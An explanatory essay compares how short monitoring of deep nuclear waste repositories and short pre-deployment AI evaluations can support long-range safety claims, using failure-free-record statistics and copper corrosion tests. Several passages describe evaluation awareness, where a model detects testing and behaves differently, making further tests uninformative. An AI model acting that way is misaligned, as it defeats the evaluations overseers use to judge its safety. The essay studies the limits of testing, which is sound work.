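# What Short Monitoring Can Establish About Long-Term Safety: Nuclear Waste Repositories and Advanced AI

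## The long claims and the short records behind them

A deep geological repository is a network of tunnels, several hundred metres underground, for the permanent disposal of spent nuclear fuel and other long-lived radioactive waste. Its builders claim that it will keep the waste away from people for thousands to hundreds of thousands of years (the claim horizon). They can watch it for some decades, perhaps a century, before they seal it (the monitoring window). People who work on waste disposal have long asked how far observations from the window can support a claim about the horizon. Developers of advanced AI now face a version of this question, because they have to use short tests to predict the behaviour of much more capable systems.

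### The KBS-3 design

The Swedish design, KBS-3, is a convenient example because the Finnish repository follows much the same plan. *Performance Confirmation for the Engineered Barrier System* (2004), a report from SKI, then Sweden's nuclear safety inspectorate, outlines the layout. Spent fuel first cools in interim storage for 30 to 40 years. SKB, the company responsible for Swedish nuclear waste, then seals it in copper canisters and lowers each one into a hole in the floor of a tunnel, about 500 metres down in crystalline rock. A ring of bentonite, a clay that swells as it absorbs water, surrounds each canister. More clay, mixed with crushed rock, fills the tunnel above.

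SKB's *Disposal method and its barriers* describes a canister that is five metres long, weighs about 25 tonnes when full and has an outer casing of copper five centimetres thick. The copper is meant to resist corrosion, and a metal insert makes the canister strong enough to withstand movements in the rock. SKB says no radioactive substances can get out while the canister is intact. The clay protects the copper from corrosion and cushions small rock movements. If a canister cracks, the clay should keep water from entering and radioactive substances from leaving. The rock provides a stable chemical environment and keeps the fuel far from anything that happens at the surface. Its fractures and pores can also hold back substances that get through the clay.

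The canister and clay are the engineered, or man-made, barriers around the waste. SKB gives a figure of at least 100,000 years for the whole system. By about then, the fuel's radioactivity will have fallen to the level of the enriched uranium it was made from.

### The calendar

The IAEA's *Monitoring of geological repositories for high level radioactive waste* (2001) divides a repository programme into seven typical stages: exploration from the surface, exploration underground, construction, emplacement of the waste, backfilling of the disposal tunnels, final sealing, and the time after closure. The first six together can take a century. SKB's *Site selection* (2011) describes Sweden's search for a site, which began in the early 1990s and ended with the choice of Forsmark, on the Baltic coast. SKB broke ground there in January 2025. According to SKB's *The Spent Fuel Repository*, disposal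 should start in the 2030s and continue for around 40 years while miners dig new tunnels alongside. By the 2080s there should be more than 60 kilometres of tunnel and some 6,000 canisters, and SKB will then seal the repository. The oldest canisters will have been underground for four or five decades by then.

Finland is further along. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government gave the company Posiva the world's first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository, 22 years after construction began. The licence runs to the end of 2070, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva expects to keep filling the repository until the 2120s, placing about 3,300 canisters at no more than 60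 a year, and then to backfill and close it.

The Finnish facility is meant to store used fuel safely for at least 100,000 years and up to a million, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Considering Timescales in the Post-closure Safety of Geological Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2009) surveyed thirteen other countries and found numerical limits that apply for at least 1,000 or 10,000 years, in some cases with no end date. The countries' calculations covered periods from 10,000 to 100 million years, and a million was the common choice. A century of observation would cover 0.01% of a million years.

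These calculations make up the safety assessment (called performance assessment in the United States), the set of models a programme uses to work out how its repository will behave over the claim horizon. The result has to meet a legal limit. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2008) requires that the annual risk of harm after closure not exceed one in a million for a representative person in the group most at risk, which corresponds to a radiation dose of roughly one per cent of the natural background. Nobody can forecast where people will live or what they will eat in 50,000 years, so the modellers assume a standard way of life and calculate the dose for that. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency therefore treats calculated doses as indicators of how well a repository isolates its waste, not as predictions. The safety claim is only that the repository will isolate its waste well enough under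 agreed assumptions about the people living above it.

### Why radiation readings are nearly uninformative

The IAEA expected that measuring radioactivity near the repository to check such a claim would find no increase, because the design should isolate the waste for many thousands of years. David Bennett and Matthew White, consultants who wrote a paper for the workshop behind the SKI report, noted that most programmes for spent fuel and high-level waste expect no releases in the first few thousand years or longer.

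A bad repository would give the same reading as a good one. Suppose the canisters in one repository will last 200,000 years, while those in another will start to fail after 5,000 because of a mistake about the groundwater. In year 60, the detectors at both sites show only natural background. A clean reading is only weak evidence against a gross blunder, such as an improperly sealed canister, because the clay and rock would delay the leak. Bennett and White thought looking for releases from the canister would mostly serve to raise public confidence.

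*A deep geological repository requires planning for two types of safety*, by Nagra, the body that plans the Swiss repository, distinguishes operational safety from post-closure safety. Operational safety covers accidents, fires and exposure while people still work in the facility, and a good record over twenty years is direct evidence of it. Post-closure safety has to hold without monitoring or repairs. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority likewise requires a system of passive barriers to maintain safety after closure. Programmes also do not count on finding and repairing faults later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency judged it extremely unlikely that monitoring would detect changes that could lead anyone to intervene.

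So monitoring has to test the assumptions and predictions in the safety assessment, which can turn out wrong within a working lifetime, instead of the outcome itself. The IAEA listed aspects of the safety case that decades of observation can test, including the flow and chemistry of groundwater, the temperature around the tunnels and the clay's uptake of water.

### Performance confirmation

Performance confirmation is the organised form of this checking. The term comes from the American programme for Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository in Nevada, and means the tests, experiments and analyses that evaluate whether the information behind a repository's safety claim is adequate. Under the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 63.131 General requirements*, the programme must supply data, where practicable, on whether conditions underground, and changes in them during construction and filling,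 stay within the limits assumed at licensing, and whether the barriers are working as intended and anticipated. The checking starts while the site is being investigated and stops at permanent closure, so individual tests can run for several decades.

The most important decisions cannot wait for those decades. According to the SKI report, licensing decisions can rest only on the information available at the time. Programmes usually repeat the safety assessment as new information comes in. In Finland, before any spent fuel had gone underground, the regulator found that the safety requirements were met, and its project manager, Antti Tynkkynen, said the operating phase would give the first experience of how the plans and systems work in practice, World Nuclear News reported. Posiva must submit an updated justification of long-term safety within ten years of the licence. By then it will have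 at best some years of temperature and groundwater data to support a claim that still covers 100,000 years or more.

In May 2004, SKI brought regulators, SKB staff and foreign specialists together at Oskarshamn, where they disagreed about whether "confirmation" was the right word for this. Some participants objected that confirming long-term performance is in many cases not strictly possible, so the term could mislead. Others replied that it meant making sure that at least certain kinds of data and models were good enough for their use in the safety assessment, and did not imply absolute proof. In another of the workshop papers, Mick Apted and two colleagues wanted regulators to spell this out, because scientists commonly use "confirmation" and "validation" in a stricter sense, tied to hypotheses that a test could refute.

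SKB avoided the problem by not using the term. It argued that in a mature programme nearly everything has some bearing on confirmation, so no part of the work needs that name. Participants also foresaw two ways outsiders might misread the term, and the workshop rejected both. Some might see a confirmation programme as a way to get a licence while important research was unfinished. Others might insist that experiments first confirm every aspect of long-term safety, which would block any licence.

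The reply is fair but incomplete. An underground experiment can run for one or two decades, far longer than the tests that supply most of the data in safety assessments, and it may reveal unexpected interactions between clay, rock and canister. But the model has to be fit for a calculation over 100,000 years. Agreement over twenty years shows that fitness only if the same processes continue to govern the system afterwards, which the experiment does not test. So the objectors were right about the word, even if the activity is worthwhile.

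### The AI case

An AI developer also has a short window, perhaps weeks or months after training a model, for pre-deployment evaluations, the tests of a model before release. Testers set the model tasks, try to talk it into giving dangerous help, and check whether it deceives or cheats. They may also run a deployment simulation, in which they replay past user conversations with the unreleased model and use its answers to forecast its behaviour in use. After release, early use provides more evidence. Unlike copper in a repository, which corrodes at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently from how it would in use.

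People want to use AI test results to judge how a model will behave over days of unsupervised work with access to real computer systems, and whether far more capable later models will be safe too. The claim horizon for AI is thus mostly a range of conditions, whereas for a repository it is mostly a length of time. Anyone who applies the results to a new system assumes that it falls within the same capability regime, a range of ability and freedom of action within which the results still apply. There is no agreed way to tell where such a regime ends.

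### Three gaps between record and claim

People's claims extend beyond their observations to longer times, changed conditions and larger numbers. Evidence that narrows one of these gaps may not narrow another, but the three are easy to confuse because a repository has all of them at once.

A process can be too slow to notice during a short monitoring period and still decide the outcome over a longer one. Corrosion that averages only half a micrometre a year will get through a copper canister wall five centimetres thick in 100,000 years. After fifty years at that rate, it will have removed 25 micrometres, less than the width of most human hairs. Careful measurement over those fifty years can support a long-term prediction if the rate holds steady, but it will make the canister look safer than it is if the rate rises with age.

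Conditions will also change. During monitoring, the repository is open, drained and full of air. SKI reported SKB's view that monitoring in the first phase of operation would probably reveal more about transient processes than about the closed repository, in which groundwater pressure is back to normal, the free oxygen is gone and a large mass of rock is moderately warm. Other changes will come much later, beyond any monitoring period. *Climate Considerations in Long-Term Safety Assessments for Nuclear Waste Repositories*, by Näslund, Brandefelt and Claesson Liljedahl, describes scenarios for the Swedish repository that range from strong global warming through deep permafrost to large ice sheets. Another fifty years of monitoring under today's climate would not narrow this gap between the conditions monitored and the conditions the repository will face. In AI, this gap is the widest of the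 three, because the next model differs from the last in what it can do and what people allow it to do, which are the respects that matter.

A small trial can miss rare flaws that a larger system is likely to contain, even when time and conditions stay the same. SKB's full-scale trial at its Äspö underground laboratory has six electrically heated canisters, and the repository will have about 6,000. If one canister in a thousand had a serious flaw, the repository would hold about six of them, but the chance of finding one in the trial would be about 0.6 per cent. According to SKI, SKB planned to narrow this gap by starting with 200 to 400 real canisters before regular operation, but even 400 would have only about a one in three chance of including a flawed one. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. If a model does something harmful once in a million conversations, ten thousand test conversations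 have about a one per cent chance of showing it, while a hundred million conversations with the public would produce it about a hundred times.

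## What a record without failures can establish

The simplest way to use a short record is to count the years or trials without a failure. Engineers who assess software for aircraft and reactors have studied this kind of evidence for decades. They need assumptions to turn the count into a forecast, and most of the problems come from those assumptions.

### Fifty clean years

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much one can trust a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. They assumed that the program's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next unit of time given that it has not failed so far, is the same however long it has run. If the rate is λ, the chance of running without failure for a further time t is e^(−λt).

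The observer does not know λ. Suppose she starts by treating every value as equally plausible. A long clean run is improbable if λ is large, so after seeing one she gives each value of λ a weight of e^(−λt₀), its chance of producing that run. She then averages e^(−λt) over the weighted values and gets a very simple result:

chance of no failure for a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A repository that has gone 50 years without a failure has a 50% chance of going another 50. Its chance of going another 10,000 is 50/10,050, or about 0.5%. The chance stays at or above 90% for only about the next five and a half years, a ninth of the length of the record.

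The 0.5% applies to an observer who knows nothing except the record, so it is not a forecast that the repository will leak. Littlewood and Strigini called this observer's starting beliefs rather unrealistic. Another common way to represent ignorance gives about 7% instead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns of such conflicts and recommends a prior (the beliefs an observer holds before seeing the data) that uses all the available information, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

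Littlewood and Strigini's general formula makes room for such information. They described the prior by two numbers, a and b, which act roughly like a record of a failures in b earlier years. The chance of surviving a further time t is then

[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a

and a = 1 with b = 0 gives back the simple formula. They applied it to a program that needed an even chance of running for a million hours, after a test of only a thousand. A prior with a = 0.11 and b = 837 leads to that conclusion. But an observer with this prior already gave the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began. Priors with a larger a started even closer to 50%.

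The same thing happens with a repository. For an observer who keeps a = 1 to conclude, after 50 years without a failure, that the next 10,000 have a 90% chance of passing without one, her b must be almost 90,000 years. With that b, she already put the chance of 10,000 years without a failure at 89.995% before the first canister went in, so 50 years of monitoring raised her estimate by 0.005 percentage points.

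### The rule of three

People who would rather not state a prior can use the rule of three. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance that it never occurs in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The rule takes this value as an upper limit on p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has not seen a particular complication in 100 operations cannot exclude a rate of 3%.

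*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that "95% confidence" in this bound means that if the true rate were above it, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5%. Saying that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound is a different claim, which requires a prior. Both give the same number if the prior treats all rates as equally plausible.

The rule is also poorly suited to combining several probabilities because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, its pessimism compounds. An analyst who multiplied the 95% bounds for the canister, the clay and the rock would get a figure far more cautious than a 95% bound, and could not fairly compare it with a single bound for another design.

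### Six thousand canisters

SKB plans to bury some 6,000 canisters. Suppose all of them had been underground for 50 years and we knew that none had failed. This is generous, because the canisters go in over about four decades and the clay and rock would delay any leak. The record would cover 300,000 canister-years. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a constant hazard rate would be about 3 in 300,000 per year, or 1 in 100,000. At that rate, about 9.5% of the canisters (some 570) would fail within 10,000 years, and 63% within 100,000.

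Canisters are more likely to wear out than to fail at a constant rate. In wear-out failure the hazard rate rises with age, as it does for car tyres. Engineers often describe it with a Weibull distribution, in which the share of units that have failed by age t is

1 − e^(−(t/η)^k)

The parameter η sets the time scale, and the shape k sets how the hazard changes with age. When k is 1, the hazard is constant, as before. When k is 3, the hazard grows with the square of age, so it is a hundred times higher in year 500 than in year 50. The clean record limits 6,000 × (50/η)^k to about 3 for any k. The table shows how many canisters could still fail under that limit.

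| Shape k | Hazard rate | Could fail within 1,000 years | Could fail within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls with age | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | constant | 1% | 9.5% |
| 2 | grows in proportion to age | 18% | practically all |
| 3 | grows with the square of age | 98% | practically all |

A falling hazard might describe bad welds, which tend to show up early if at all. The chance of seeing no failures in the first 50 years is 5% in every row, so the record gives no reason to prefer one row to another. An observer could estimate k from failures at different ages, but the record has none. Steady corrosion at the same slow rate in every canister is a more extreme case than the last row, because none would fail for a very long time and then they all would.

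Butler and Finelli (1993) describe the same difficulty for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the failure rate changes over time, they note, a tester has to estimate it separately for each point in time that matters, which takes even more testing than estimating a constant rate. A repository programme cannot do this because it has no 5,000-year-old canisters to test.

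### Many units, one design

Counting canister-years treats each canister as a separate experiment. That is reasonable for flaws that vary between canisters, such as a bad weld. But a mistake such as a false assumption about the groundwater affects all of them, so fifty years of operation test that assumption only once, however many canisters there are.

Suppose an observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After 300,000 independent canister-years without a failure, she should give any one canister a 97% chance of lasting another 10,000 years. But if the only possible failure would affect every canister at once, she has only 50 years of evidence, and the chance falls to 0.5%.

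Software engineers once hoped that programs written separately by different teams would fail independently. The computer would run several versions and take a majority vote. If each of three versions failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of this idea, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on average 0.07% of the time, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others. A failure by one team's program suggests that the input is difficult, so another team's program is also more likely to fail on it.

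A clean record also cannot show that failures are independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together less than once in a billion hours, but they actually do so once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would probably produce no joint failures, so the testers might well conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

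Copies of an AI model are less independent than the 27 programs, because nobody wrote them separately. They have the same learned parameters, so an input that causes one copy to misbehave will tend to do the same to the others. A developer who runs a thousand copies at once can complete test conversations a thousand times faster. This helps her estimate how often the model does something under the tested conditions, but she has still tested only one model. If the tests left out a situation that triggers harmful behaviour, every copy that encounters it could misbehave, perhaps on the same day.

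### A million conversations

Suppose testers hold a million conversations with a model and never see a certain harmful act. By the rule of three, the model could still do it as often as three times per million conversations. At that rate, a service that handles a billion conversations would produce about 3,000 cases.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries, and calls this a first-order approximation that assumes independent queries under fixed conditions. The average number of failures depends only on the rate staying the same. Independence affects how failures cluster and how much evidence the test provides. Suppose testers write 1,000 scenarios and have a computer produce 1,000 variants of each. If the model treats all variants of a scenario alike, the million conversations amount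 to only 1,000 trials. The bound rises to 3 in 1,000, or three million failures in a billion conversations. Testers can instead draw on real conversations, as in a deployment simulation, which makes the sample more like actual use but does not reduce the number of trials they need.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to published safety tests. Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, measures evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result from a dangerous model divided by its probability from an acceptable one. A result with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence. AdvBench, a public test, has 520 prompts. If a dangerous model does harm once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often, a clean result on AdvBench has a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought before the test that a model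 was equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable would still see a 43% chance that it was dangerous.

Clean results are much more useful for common harms. If a bad model does harm in 1% of prompts, requiring 299 clean prompts keeps the chance of passing it below 5%. Kaur also calculated a limit for rare harms, again comparing a dangerous model with one that is half as harmful. If the dangerous model does harm in fewer than about 1.4 of every 100,000 prompts, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds that the tested model is the dangerous one.

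Kaur proposes getting around this limit with a test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a team of attackers could draw harmful output from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team failed against a model, that one result would be about as strong evidence that the model is acceptable as 4,400 clean prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and the advantage depends entirely on them. Using such a test requires knowing how dangerous models respond to it, and there may be no examples to learn from for the rarest and worst harms.

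### The limits of testing for aircraft

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reached much the same conclusion as Littlewood and Strigini with a different argument. They started from a common requirement for flight software, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. To see one failure, a tester would have to wait 1.14 million years on average with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 computers.

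Butler and Finelli then asked whether fixing bugs along the way would help. In an earlier experiment, six repairs had cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. At the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. At the 130th, it was 70 times. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Later ones cause failures so rarely that each takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less.

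Systems that act rarely but that testers can run quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could show that a program with one input a month meets the same requirement, if each test took a tenth of a second. AI developers have a similar advantage, since they can run conversations far faster than any one user would. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests possible. They wrote that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the equipment that runs the tests and marks the answers is trustworthy.

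They thought their basic message still held, but complained that others had credited them with a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had never named one, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. They would now put more weight on confidence. No one ever knows for certain that a system meets a stated failure rate, so a claim should come with the probability that it is true.

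*Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) puts the failure rate that tests could justify at perhaps one failure per 10,000 hours for each critical system on an aircraft. With 100 such systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, that rate would allow 500,000 fatal crashes annually. The actual number of airliner accidents was about 40, from all causes, so the software was far more reliable than testing alone could show.

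Part of Bishop's explanation is that engineers repair software after it fails, and that most failures do not cause an accident. In his example, the software on a fleet of aircraft has one dangerous bug. Engineers have a 10% chance of fixing it after each failure, and each failure has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident. If the airline grounds the fleet after each failure, the expected total over the fleet's life is ten failures and 0.01 accidents. This argument works well for systems whose failures people notice, survive and correct, but not for a sealed repository, which has to work without repairs. For AI, it covers a chatbot's ordinary mistakes but not a harm so large that even one case would be unacceptable.

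### When more clean tests should lower confidence

An engineer can rarely justify a complete prior, and one chosen for mathematical convenience may contain beliefs she does not hold. Researchers at City, University of London, and elsewhere have developed conservative Bayesian inference for this problem. The engineer states only the beliefs she can defend, for instance 75% confidence that a program fails at most once in 100,000 demands. She then looks for the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

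This caution greatly lengthens the failure-free record an assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered a program required to have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor's prior treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, she needs 4,602 demands without a failure. If she specifies only the probabilities that the same prior gives to three broad ranges, she needs between about 39,000 and 47,000.

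A strong prior belief that a system is safe can also reduce the testing needed. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses self-driving cars as an example. To show with 95% confidence that its cars kill no more people per mile than American drivers do, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule of three again. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than that, it would need 69 million. The paper suggests a more modest claim about a limited period, such as a 90% chance of no accident in the next year. A company can start with a few cars and expand the fleet as miles without an accident build up.

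*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that, under some reasonable-looking beliefs, an assessor who keeps seeing a program pass its tests should eventually lose confidence in it. In a simplified example, the assessor starts with a 75% chance that the program is good and fails once in 100,000 demands, and a 24% chance that it fails once in 10,000, which is too often. She gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the program is bad but the tests cannot reveal it, perhaps because they are too easy or because the marking misses failures.

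After 50,000 clean tests she is 97.5% confident that the program is good, since one that failed once in 10,000 tests would almost certainly have failed by now. After 500,000 clean tests her confidence drops to 34%. Even a good program should have failed about five times by then, so tests that do not work have become a more likely explanation for the lack of failures.

In Salako and Zhao's model, a program whose successes and failures come in long runs plays the same role. Early successes predict more successes, even if the program is unreliable overall. A few failures can then raise confidence in the long term, because they rule out an endless run of successes. The result changes if the program might be perfect. If a faultless program replaces the good one in the example, the assessor's confidence rises to 98.7% and stays there. It can't go higher because a faultless program and a useless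 test produce the same record.

The drop in confidence depends on the assessor giving no credence to failure rates far below one in 100,000, and on the conservative method, which picks out the least favourable arrangement of her beliefs. Still, a useless test is a real possibility both for leak detectors around a repository and for AI models that can detect when they are being tested. Kaur notes that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, further tests can reveal nothing beyond that one choice.

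A record can also mislead if it lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs from software that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. The software can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger, and a coarse log may record a failure but not its type. They found that conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the logs cautiously.

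### Where a justified prior could come from

If a clean record adds so little, most of the confidence must come from elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini considered the track record of similar products. If a method has worked n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion, the chance that it works the next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%. No deep repository for spent fuel has yet lasted the full period its safety claim covers, so n is zero and the formula gives 50%. AI developers have earlier models, but the formula assumes that the next model is the same kind of thing, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary software. Whether a series of small steps from one model to the next could fill this gap is a separate question.

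Evidence from similar conditions loses much of its value when applied to new ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to an area with fewer difficult situations. Although the new area is easier and the assessor is already 80% confident in the car, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old area replace only about 120 in the new one.

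Another source is the history of safety claims. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, suggest that companies and regulators study how often such claims have turned out wrong, and how badly. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, but thinks it could fail once in 1,000 if that claim is mistaken. She should then assume a risk of about one in 100,000 per use. Almost all of that risk comes from the 1% doubt, so lowering the claimed failure rate tenfold would hardly change it. Strigini (2025) gave a cruder example in a talk. If one new airliner model in ten crashed once in 100 flights, a passenger on a newly certified model would face a risk of about one in 1,000, even if the other nine never crashed. Such a history exists for aircraft, but not yet for repositories over thousands of years or for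 AI systems much more capable than today's.

Any further confidence has to come from knowing how the system works. Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers can trust a mechanical structure under normal stress if they build it to withstand more stress than it will ever meet. This works because engineers know which stresses matter and because a little more stress usually does only a little more damage. Neither is normally true of software, where one unusual combination of inputs can cause a failure even if similar inputs caused no problems. A copper canister is more like the mechanical structure, because its wall thins long before it leaks and chemists can measure how fast.

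## Extrapolating corrosion and other slow degradation

To predict how long a canister wall will last, engineers measure how fast it corrodes, work out what drives the corrosion, and calculate when the wall will be gone. They use much the same method for glass that dissolves in groundwater and rock salt that creeps into tunnels. People who agree on the measurements can still disagree about what drives the corrosion, and so about whether the measured rate will continue.

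### The test parcels at Äspö

Between 1996 and 1999, SKB installed seven test parcels about 450 metres underground in its Äspö laboratory. It designed the experiment, known as LOT (long-term test of buffer material), mainly to study the bentonite clay. According to *Corrosion of copper after 20 years exposure in the bentonite field tests* (Johansson, Svensson and colleagues, 2020), each parcel has a copper pipe 4.7 metres long, with an electric heater inside and 38 rings of bentonite stacked around it. Three parcels ran at up to 90°C, close to what SKB expects in the repository, and the other four had maximum temperatures between 120 and 150°C.

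Each parcel also held four small copper plates, called coupons, in the clay. Staff weighed them before the test, so their weight loss gives the average depth of corrosion. When SKB retrieved the first parcels after one to two years, the coupons had lost between 3.7 and 4.8 micrometres, or about 3 micrometres a year. At that rate, a canister wall 50 millimetres thick would last about 17,000 years, far short of the 100,000 that SKB claims.

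According to SKB, the copper reacted with air left in the clay and gaps when the parcels were installed, and this air soon ran out. The later parcels can be used to check this explanation.

| Time underground | Copper lost from coupons | Average rate per year | Time to lose 50 mm at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 years | 3.7–4.8 µm | about 3 µm | about 17,000 years |
| 6 years | 1.5–2.5 µm | 0.25–0.4 µm | 120,000–200,000 years |
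| 20 years | 0.6–1.3 µm | 0.03–0.065 µm | 770,000–1.7 million years |

The lifetimes in the last column are not forecasts. They differ by a factor of up to a hundred, mainly because SKB retrieved the parcels at different times. Each rate averages a fast early phase with whatever came after it, and Johansson and colleagues warn that such averages do not represent long-term corrosion.

The three rows also do not follow one piece of copper through time. The twenty-year coupons lost less copper than others had lost in one or two years. Since lost copper does not return, the parcels must have differed at the start, perhaps in how much air they held or how quickly the clay took up water. Subtracting one row from another therefore cannot give the corrosion rate for the later years. But if corrosion had continued at 3 micrometres a year, the twenty-year coupons would have lost about 60 micrometres,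 and they lost about one. That is good evidence against a straight-line extrapolation, at least for copper packed in clay.

### The oxygen budget

If the air explanation is right, the oxygen in the parcel at the start limits how much copper can corrode, however long the test runs. Johansson and colleagues estimated that the gaps, clay and sand in a parcel initially held about 70 litres of air, containing 0.65 moles of oxygen. Each oxygen molecule can turn four copper atoms into cuprite, a copper oxide. If all the oxygen reacted this way and the corrosion were spread evenly over the pipe, it would remove 13.2 micrometres of copper.

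The pipes were too big to weigh, so the researchers estimated their losses from the copper that had moved into the surrounding clay. Averaged over the whole pipe, the loss after twenty years was about 2 micrometres in the 90°C parcel and 5 to 6 in the hotter one. There was enough oxygen to explain these losses, unless the groundwater that SKB piped in pushed much of the air out first. In that case, the remaining oxygen would account for about 4.3 micrometres, slightly less than the hotter pipe lost. The researchers thought this was close enough, because the water tubes had stood open to the tunnel for four months before the heaters came on and could have let in more air.

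The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) reviewed the results in *Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens granskning av SKB:s analys och rapportering av kopparkorrosionsresultat från försökspaketen A3* (2021). It put the total damage from trapped oxygen in a real repository at about half a millimetre, or 1% of the canister wall. After that, the main threat is sulphide, a form of sulphur that is dissolved in the groundwater and that microbes can also produce:

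HS⁻ + 2Cu + H⁺ → Cu₂S + H₂

The depth of copper lost after t years is then roughly

loss = (loss to trapped oxygen) + (rate of loss to sulphide) × t

For the wall to last 100,000 years, sulphide corrosion has to stay below about 0.5 micrometres a year. Corrosion at that rate would use up 0.035 moles of sulphide per square metre of copper each year. *Assessment of canister degradation for the encapsulation of spent nuclear fuel* (Strömberg, Calota and colleagues, 2023) gives a groundwater sulphide concentration of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ moles per litre. Even at the top of that range, corroding one square metre at that rate would take all the sulphide from 3,500 litres of water every year. Sulphide crosses intact clay only by slow diffusion, so the real supply should be much smaller.

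Strömberg and colleagues at SSM also looked at a case in which the clay has largely washed away in every hole and sulphide stays at the top of the range. In that case, only a handful of the 6,000 canisters would fail within a million years. The forecast for copper therefore depends largely on groundwater and clay, and it is based more on measurements at Forsmark than on the test parcels.

LOT could not measure the sulphide term because the water at Äspö contains very little sulphide. The twenty-year parcels had only traces of copper sulphide on and near the metal, and SSM concluded that this was too little to show clearly how sulphide affects copper. Twenty years of testing gave good evidence that the fast phase ends, but very little evidence about the slow phase, which would last for nearly all of the 100,000 years.

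### Does copper corrode in water without oxygen?

In 1986, the Swedish researcher Gunnar Hultquist reported that copper in pure water gave off hydrogen, which suggested that copper could take oxygen from the water molecules themselves. If so, the supply of free oxygen would not limit corrosion, because a repository will never run out of water. Researchers still cite his paper, for example in *Trust in corrosion analysis for canister materials* (Stephan-Scherb and Panjiyar, 2025).

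Strömberg and colleagues describe two versions of the reaction. In standard chemistry, copper and water can form cuprite and hydrogen, but the reaction stops once the hydrogen reaches a pressure of about a billionth of a bar. Hultquist's supporters proposed that a different compound forms, perhaps CuOH, which would let the reaction continue up to about a thousandth of a bar. Other laboratories have tried and failed to isolate this compound. Even if it exists, hydrogen would have to escape through the clay and rock before more copper could react, and the SSM staff judged that this would make the corrosion negligible. They expected the groundwater to contain some hydrogen already, which would slow the corrosion further, but conceded that there were few measurements from the site.

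The twenty-year LOT results revived the argument. SSM heard from MKG, an office through which Swedish environmental groups follow the waste programme, and from Peter Szakálos and Christofer Leygraf, corrosion researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Both MKG and the researchers believed that nearly all the corrosion in LOT had happened without oxygen. In another Äspö experiment, microbes had used up the oxygen in groundwater within days, and a test tunnel in Switzerland had lost its oxygen within months. They said the presence of cuprite didn't settle the question, since it would form with or without oxygen. The two researchers called the result evidence of catastrophic corrosion.

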